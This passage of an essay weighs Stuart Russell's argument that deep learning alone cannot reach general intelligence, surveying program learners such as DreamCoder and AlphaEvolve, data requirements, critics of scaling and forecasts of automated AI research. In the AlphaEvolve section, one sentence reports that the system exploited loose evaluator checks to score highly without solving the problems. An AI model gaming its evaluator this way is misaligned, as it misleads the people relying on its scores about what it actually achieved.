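NET-VISA works from detections that a separate program extracts from the vibrations, so that program's mistakes limit what NET-VISA can do. *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations* (2025) describes deep networks trained to extract these detections. Combining such networks with NET-VISA would give the arrangement that Russell predicted in 2022, in which a network handles perception and the reasoning uses explicit knowledge.

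### Characters as pen strokes

People wrote NET-VISA's program. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that writes its own small program for each new concept. The concepts were handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with recordings of the pen movements.

Bayesian program learning treats a character as a program for drawing it. A program might draw one stroke from two basic movements, then start a second stroke halfway along the first. Running the program again with small random changes produces another handwritten copy. From one image, the system finds the five programs most likely to have drawn it. To recognise the character again, it adjusts these programs to each new image and chooses the image they fit best.

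Before the test, the system studied 30 other alphabets to learn which movements are common and how much people's handwriting varies. It then saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to pick out the same character among 20 from its alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people, who answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. When Lake and colleagues allowed only one stroke per character, the error rate rose to 14 per cent, so building characters from parts was important.

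An inferred program explains a character by describing how someone could have drawn it. But the system cannot prove that anyone drew it that way, so this is induction with strong prior knowledge rather than explanation-based generalisation as in the stacking example. The comparison with networks was also uneven, because the designers built the idea of a stroke into their system, which learned from pen movements while the networks learned only from images.

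Three years of further work did not settle the matter. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, found that most researchers had moved to an easier test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. One popular design, the prototypical network, made 4 per cent errors on the easier test with extra training characters, but 13.7 per cent on the original. Then Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, used attention to match the parts of two images, and their network beat both people and the program learner. These are the error rates on the original test:

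| Learner | After 30 alphabets | After 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | Not applicable |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network of 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated copies as extra characters | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison with people, because most people know only one or a few alphabets. The program learner was far ahead in that column until Polis and Ilin rotated every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated the results as new characters. This nearly closed the gap, and it needs much less knowledge than a theory of handwriting. A network can therefore learn to recognise characters from one example without representing them as programs.

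Programs kept a clearer advantage in drawing. When judges compared new examples drawn by people and by the program learner, they identified the machine's only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) reports that newer image-generating networks draw more like people than earlier ones, though still not as well. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a method that studies no other alphabets. Its drawings are convincing, and its recognition is good, though not as good as people's.

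### Reusable routines from solved problems

Strokes are a good vocabulary for characters and useless for most other things. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, tried to make a system build its own vocabulary for each subject. DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and a set of practice problems, typically 100 to 200, and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for short programs that solve the problems. A neural network guides the search by predicting which operations each problem needs.
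2. It looks for pieces that several solutions have in common. If making a piece into a named routine shortens the library and the solutions taken together, the piece joins the library.
3. It invents random problems with the new library, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions as well as the real ones.

In one run, DreamCoder learned a routine that picks out the items in a list that pass a given test. It used this routine to build one that finds the largest number, and used that in turn to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. This sorting program has only five calls to routines, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by trying programs one by one would take more than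 10^72 years.

The difference comes from the size of the search, which is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the number of steps. With ten operations, there are 10^32 possible programs of 32 steps. If a larger library has 30 routines but the program needs only five steps, there are 30^5, or about 24 million. If the network can narrow each choice to five likely routines, 3,125 remain. A library full of rarely used routines would add choices at each step without reducing the number of steps much, which is the same utility problem that PRODIGY had.

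On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before training and 79.6 per cent after it, with ten minutes for each problem. With the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3 per cent, against 82.4 per cent for the best competitor. It also found 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. In the process, it built routines for adding and multiplying vectors, then one for forces that weaken with the square of distance, which it used for both gravity and electric charge.

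DreamCoder comes nearest so far to the cumulative discovery of concepts that Russell lists as missing from AI. But the problems were tidy, and the researchers chose them so that easy ones led to harder ones. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only the most basic operations of a 1959 programming language, it took five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 beginners' exercises.

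### Networks that explain examples

In DreamCoder the network only guides a search, and the general rule is always a program. Tom Mitchell, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on explanation-based generalisation, worked with Sebastian Thrun in the early 1990s on a method that uses networks to construct the explanations as well. Mitchell and Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* replaces the written domain theory with networks that have already learned the effects of a robot's actions.

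The stacking example shows how this works. Suppose earlier networks have learned to predict an object's weight and how much more weight a table could bear. A new network has to learn this safety margin directly from an object's features. The first example is a red box with a volume of 2 and a density of 0.5, on a table that can bear 5, so the margin is 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. The earlier networks explain the example by predicting the margin from the features. Backpropagation through them then gives the slope for each feature, meaning how fast the margin would change with it:

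| Feature | Slope of the margin |
|---|---|
| Volume | −0.5 |
| Density | −2 |
| Colour | 0 |

The new network trains on the slopes as well as the answer:

error = (error in the margin)² + trust × sum of (errors in the slopes)²

One example now provides four pieces of information, including that colour makes no difference. Trust in the earlier networks increases with how well they predicted the observed answer, which protects the learner from a bad theory.

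But the slopes are accurate only near the example. For a box with a volume of 4 and a density of 1.5, following the slopes in a straight line gives a margin of 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, which looks safe, but the box weighs 6 and would break the table. The symbolic rule, that volume times density must be less than 5, is correct for every volume and density.

Thrun and Mitchell (1993), in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, tested the method on a simulated robot. It needed significantly fewer examples than ordinary training, and it worked with domain theories that ranged from very strong to very weak. *An approach to learning mobile robot navigation* describes a later test in which a real robot took less than ten minutes to learn, by trial and error, to drive to a marked object in an office. The robot relied mainly on ordinary learning at first, then mainly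 on explanation as the networks that predicted the effects of its actions improved.

These experiments were small, but they show that a network can use prior knowledge to explain an example and learn more from it, and that it can acquire this knowledge by induction. The third premise of Russell's argument, about explanation, therefore does not depend on the first, about circuits.

### Rules from a teacher

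A person can also supply rules during learning, when it is clearer which ones the system lacks. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes an agent that learns to tell toy trucks apart in a simulated setting. The agent combines a pretrained vision network with a store of written rules. At first it knows that trucks have loads and cabins, but not what types of truck exist.

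When the agent misidentifies a truck, the teacher gives the right name and asks for the agent's reason. If the agent has none, the teacher states a rule, such as that dump trucks have dumpers. If the agent mistakes another part for a dumper, the teacher can say so, and the agent stores that part as a counterexample. If the part is a dumper, the teacher explains that another kind of truck has one too and names a part that distinguishes the two. The agent's answer shows the teacher whether it lacked a rule or misrecognised a part, and the agent can correct either problem at once without retraining the network.

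Park and colleagues counted mistakes over 120 trucks and averaged them across 30 runs. With four types of truck, an agent that learned rules made fewer mistakes than one that learned only from pictures and names, and an agent that also explained itself made the fewest. With five types, some of which differed only in their cabins, an agent that learned rules without giving explanations did slightly worse than one without rules. It could not recognise the cabins reliably, so it applied correct rules to the wrong parts. Rules helped again when the agent began with better vision or had its explanations corrected.

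Park and colleagues compared only versions of the same agent. They did not test whether a current language model that accepts images would do as well if given the teacher's rules in its prompt. The teacher's rules were also always true, which we cannot expect of real teachers.

### Language models that write the programs

DreamCoder's network could help only with the kind of problem it was trained on. A language model trained on an enormous amount of code can suggest a plausible program for almost any problem, so it can replace much of the blind search. Ordinary software then runs the suggested programs and keeps the ones that work.

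Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies four-by-four tables with 7 × 7 = 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

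AlphaEvolve needs a correct evaluator. In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues reported on its work on 67 mathematical problems and warned that it readily exploited loose checks to get high scores without solving the problem. It also needs a score that improves gradually, because otherwise it cannot distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones.

Other systems learn from the programs that fail. Julien Pourcel and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for ARC-AGI puzzles. A program that produces the wrong grids is still a correct solution to a different puzzle whose answers are those grids. Training on these accidental solutions along with the real ones helped the models propose better programs, much as training on invented problems helped DreamCoder. The system solved 52 per cent of a public set of puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI.

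Language models can also write programs that describe how an environment works. In 2025 Wasu Piriyakulkij and colleagues used one to write many small programs from a short recording of a video game, each describing one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a ladder. Their system gave more weight to the programs that predicted the recording well, then used the weighted programs to plan its moves. It could play levels that were not in the recording. The approach is close to Arora and colleagues' work on earthquakes, except that a language model wrote the statements instead of a person. However, the system received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it did not have to find them in the picture.

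In January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described a method that combines program search with training. It keeps adjusting a language model's weights while searching for a solution to a single problem. With an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's answer to a question Paul Erdős had asked about splitting whole numbers into two sets.

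### Programs or networks

Both sides can claim these successes. The critics can say that the finished solutions are programs, which are exact, readable and easy to check. Google, for example, uses a short rule that AlphaEvolve wrote to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. It chose the rule over a network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could understand it. The game strategies that language models wrote also scored higher as programs than as networks.

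Defenders of deep learning can answer that a network did the hard part, which was writing programs worth running. The software that runs a program contains no knowledge of the subject. Anyone could have run billions of random programs in 1990, but hardly any would have been useful. The AlphaEvolve team got worse results when it either removed the repeated search or used only a small language model, so the system needs both the search and a larger model.

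The evidence therefore supports Russell's view that programs are a better language than weights for stating an exact general rule. It gives much less support to the claim that deep learning cannot produce such rules. Whether a network combined with an ordinary computer still counts as deep learning "alone" is mostly a matter of definition, because any developer can give a network a computer to run its programs on. The hybrids also differ from the systems Russell predicted in 2022, in that people can inspect the finished program but not the network's reasons for proposing it.

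Language models have been less successful at building a library. In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two systems that were supposed to store useful routines while solving mathematical problems. The systems almost never reused a stored routine, and their gains came mainly from correcting mistakes and making several attempts. The models were weaker than today's, but the result is a reason to check that a system reuses what it stores before crediting it with cumulative learning.

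Perception remains the hardest problem for systems that rely on programs alone. People can write rules for how earthquake waves travel because seismologists have worked it out, and for how a pen draws a letter because the movements are simple. But nobody can write comparable rules for how a giraffe's neck appears in every photograph, drawing and toy. Someone could easily write into a program that giraffes have long necks, but as with the truck cabins, that fact would be of little use without a network that can find the neck.

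## Whether general intelligence needs this kind of learning

Any system with general abilities will probably include a network that has learned from a great many examples, if only to recognise what it sees. This rules out general intelligence only if general intelligence requires quick learning and developers cannot make up for slow learning with more data.

### What counts as general

Russell's 2022 definition requires a system to learn quickly, and Chollet's measure gives a lower score to a system that needs more practice. By either standard, a slow learner is not generally intelligent, whatever it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not limit how much data the system may use.

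Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to the word "general". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he argues that evolution gave people only the abilities that helped them survive. If human intelligence were general, he says, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. He adds that, according to theorems in machine learning, any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. His objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't affect Russell's argument much, because Russell's definition covers only the areas where people can perform well.

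### A system that needs a million times more data

Suppose a system needs a million times as much experience as a person to learn anything, but its developers can get that much for every existing job. If a person learns a job in 2,000 hours, about a working year, the system needs 2 billion hours. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to record that much by filming everyone involved at work.

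| What there is to learn | A person needs | The system needs | Time to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job that a million people do | 2,000 hours | 2 billion hours | 1 year |
| A job that a thousand people do | 2,000 hours | 2 billion hours | 1,000 years |
| How one office of 50 people works | 100 hours | 100 million hours | 1,000 years |
| What one client likes | 1 hour | 1 million hours | 114 years, day and night |

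We have assumed that the system gets its data for the first two rows, from simulation if not from recordings. On the day it finished training, it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. But it could not learn the ways of a particular office or client, take over a job invented last year, or help in the first weeks of an epidemic caused by an unknown virus.

However, existing jobs require a lot of this kind of learning. A solicitor has to absorb the facts of each new case, and a nurse has to notice how one patient differs from the last. A system that could do "every existing job" would therefore need to do a good deal of quick learning, so the definitions differ less than they appear to.

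Current language models differ considerably from the imagined system. Pretraining them took an enormous amount of text, but they can read a case file in seconds and work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. They resemble the system most in the third row, because they rely on notes for what an employee learns over months.

### Whether the world holds enough examples

Russell's premise that the world has too few examples depends partly on whether simulated examples count. Simulation can supply experience that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to collect in the real world. One of the hosts of Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* pointed out that several newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them to real roads.

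Javed replied by asking how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation. They would have had to find and fix each important difference between the simulated and real roads, so the method suits only problems that justify a large team. Sutton added that any simulation is tiny compared with the world and will leave out, for example, how a robot's motors wear down or what another person is thinking.

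These are good reasons not to rely on simulation alone, but a simulator can be useful without being complete, and engineers don't always have to build it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system assembled a rough simulator of a video game from a short recording, then used it to plan. Javed thinks agents should do this, because an agent that has learned its own simulator can correct it when a prediction fails.

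Developers can also have models invent their own practice problems. Sutton calls such synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed objects that someone has to decide which data are good. If you want a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, you first need an expert who knows what useful practice looks like. This objection doesn't apply to mathematics, where Lean can check a proof without an expert. It is much stronger for drones, and stronger still for negotiation or psychotherapy, where nobody has an automatic check.

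Another source of examples is the work that deployed copies do. Suppose a government changes a tax rule, and a network needs a million cases to learn the new one. If 10,000 copies each handle 20 tax forms a day, together they see 200,000 cases a day and have enough after five days. A slow learner can keep up as long as:

copies × cases per copy per day × days before the rule changes ≥ cases needed

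More copies don't help with a client whose affairs are unlike anyone else's, because only one copy deals with that client. Javed makes a similar complaint about Tab, Cursor's model for completing code as programmers type. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and makes one update to the weights they all share, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want to teach it something else.

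Robots have always been short of training data because the web contains far less recorded movement than text. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes clothes-folding robots whose pretrained model can learn a new behaviour from a single demonstration. The developers then train it on failures that appear only after the robots have worked for a long time. The robots folded 778 garments of nine types with a success rate of 99.1 per cent, or about seven failures. As with language models, the training that needs the most data happens once, and each later skill needs little. But folding one garment is a lot like folding another, so the result is weaker evidence about unrelated skills.

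Sometimes no more data can be collected, as when only 50 people are known to have a disease. Suppose we allow a rule to be wrong in 10 per cent of cases and accept a 5 per cent risk of an unlucky sample. The formula from learning theory then gives ln|H| = 50 × 0.1 − ln 20, which is about 2, so 50 cases are enough to choose among only seven rules. Anyone who learns to treat the disease from those patients must already have ruled out nearly all other rules, as doctors do with their knowledge of physiology.

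A network would have to do the same. When Manyika asked about sciences with little data, LeCun said the hope was to pretrain a general model on plentiful data from other sources, then fine-tune it on the few results available. Neither people nor networks have examples of events that happen only once, such as the break-up of a particular currency union, and people often judge such events badly.

Russell's premise is therefore too broad. Developers can get enough examples of things that are common, stable or easy to check, but never enough of things that are local, new or short-lived. A system can handle those only if it learns quickly from what it already knows.

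### What critics of scaling want instead

Many AI researchers doubted in early 2025 that larger models would be enough. The evidence usually cited is a survey in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Russell, who was on the panel that wrote the report, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling had seemed misplaced to him, according to zohaibahd in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*.

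The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about 20 per cent were students. They could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered those on robots, so the 76 per cent figure may come from well under 475 people.

It's also unclear what the respondents were rejecting. The question covered all current approaches, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as being about large language models. The article defines AGI by how well a system learns, and a respondent using OpenAI's definition might have answered differently. The approaches have also changed. DeepSeek had explained how it trained R1 only two months before the report appeared, and later reasoning models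 could count either as scaled-up versions of early-2025 approaches or as something new.

Another answer in the survey supports Russell more directly. Sixty-two per cent of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The proofs of November 2026 are a reason to doubt that judgement, because the systems behind them used a symbolic checker but a network produced the reasoning.

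Other prominent critics of scaling disagree with Russell about what should replace it. LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that larger language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In the conversation with Manyika, he says this is because language models learn to predict every detail of their data. This works for text, which has a limited number of possible next words, but a video has far too many possible next frames.

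LeCun wants networks to learn descriptions that leave out whatever the networks cannot predict. His example is the planets, some of which seem at times to move backwards across the sky. The rules for this motion are complicated unless one describes the Earth and the other planets as orbiting the Sun. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one part of a network to produce such descriptions and another to predict the next description from the last. A system could then plan by predicting the results of possible actions before taking them.

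This is close to what Russell wants from explicit knowledge, but LeCun's descriptions are lists of numbers inside a trained network. If JEPA worked as LeCun hopes, it would refute Russell's claim about circuits. LeCun also complains that developers fine-tune language models on common questions, but there are always uncommon ones that make an apparently brilliant model produce nonsense. This described models well until about 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with later models' success at games designed to be unlike anything in their training.

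Sutton disagrees with Russell even more sharply. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers have repeatedly wasted effort on building human knowledge into systems, and that methods which improve with more computation work better in the long run. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that language models are both a good and a bad example of this, because they improved enormously with more computation but depend on the finite supply of human writing. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, and thinks that the right training methods can solve catastrophic forgetting.

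Sutton also said that, with perhaps a rare exception, no AI system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. This is too strong, because in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of board games well enough to plan its moves, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned with them. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, but the shorthand Astra invented for those games seems to be a small counterexample.

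Russell, LeCun and Sutton agree that something important is missing, but only Russell thinks the circuit is the problem. LeCun and Sutton expect trained networks to reach human-level intelligence with some new ideas, and each now has a company working on his own ideas. Most of the 76 per cent could likewise be right that scaling falls short even if Russell is wrong about why.

### AI that does AI research

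The existing jobs in the thought experiment include AI research. If networks learned to do that research, they could look for a method that learns from fewer examples, and the method would not have to be a circuit. Deep learning could then lead to general intelligence through the method that replaced it, even if all of Russell's premises are true.

Such a search would have an advantage over the search for a cancer drug, because the results are easy to score. A researcher can fix the training text at 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, and measure how well each new method predicts other text. But Qwen3 was trained on at least 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, so if each discovery halved the text that a network needs, closing the gap would take about 18 discoveries.

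OpenAI reports fast progress towards automating its own research. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked. The company aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions.

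A second OpenAI report followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

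The agents have so far done less of the work that matters most for finding a new way to learn. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Speeding up one part of research also has a limited effect on the whole. If agents did half the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old speed, a project would take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so research would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and notes that computing power also limits progress.

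The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined score from many tests since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. It estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

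METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. METR stressed that the 80 per cent was very uncertain, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a total increase of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Current training methods work best on such tasks, so progress on vaguer ones may have accelerated less.

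METR's study was the main reason for a forecast published five days later by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

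Lifland and colleagues reached the date by extending several trends. The recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives the second half of 2027, Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation give late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. These trends are short and come mostly from the same few companies, so the agreement between the results is less reassuring than it looks.

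The group's forecasts have also changed a great deal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change in their expected dates. Even their most aggressive model then gave a less than 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but a surprise this large also suggests that the model was poor or that the new estimate is too high.

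A more basic objection is that a slow learner may be especially bad at research. A large training run can cost many millions of dollars and produces one result, so a good researcher has to learn a lot from a single case. But models can already reason well about evidence in their prompts, and the new algorithm for minimum spanning trees shows that they can have original ideas in computer science. Nobody has yet shown that they can choose a fruitful research direction and pursue it for a year. LeCun expects people to keep directing AI systems for a long time, much as a supervisor directs doctoral students, and OpenAI's description of its own research is so far consistent with that.

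If the indirect route works, Russell could be right about what general intelligence requires but badly wrong about how long scaled-up deep learning would take to reach it.

### A decade of progress and then a wall

In 2020 Russell expected deep learning to progress for about ten more years without a major new idea, and then to stall unless researchers brought back the rest of AI. Pinker replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that in some ways it had already stalled, citing the shallow understanding of assistants such as Siri. He was wrong about that, since ordinary chatbots overcame those faults within a few years, mostly through larger networks and more training.

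Russell's forecast is harder to judge, because its ten years run until 2030. The progress he expected has happened, and it went further than his examples suggested. He doubted that deep networks could make use of what they read, but language models now use what they have read to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. METR's figures show no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, though progress could stall with little warning.

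Russell could also say that researchers have avoided the wall by taking his advice. Today's strongest systems search through many possible solutions, write and run programs, and check proofs in formal logic, all of which are old ideas from outside deep learning. This is partly true, but he expected engineers to build systems out of separate parts with clear meanings, whereas developers trained one large network and gave it tools. If that counts as bringing back the rest of AI, his forecast would be very hard to prove wrong. Fields where no computer can check the answers offer a clearer test. If progress there stops in the next few years while mathematics and programming continue to advance, Russell will have been right to expect a wall.
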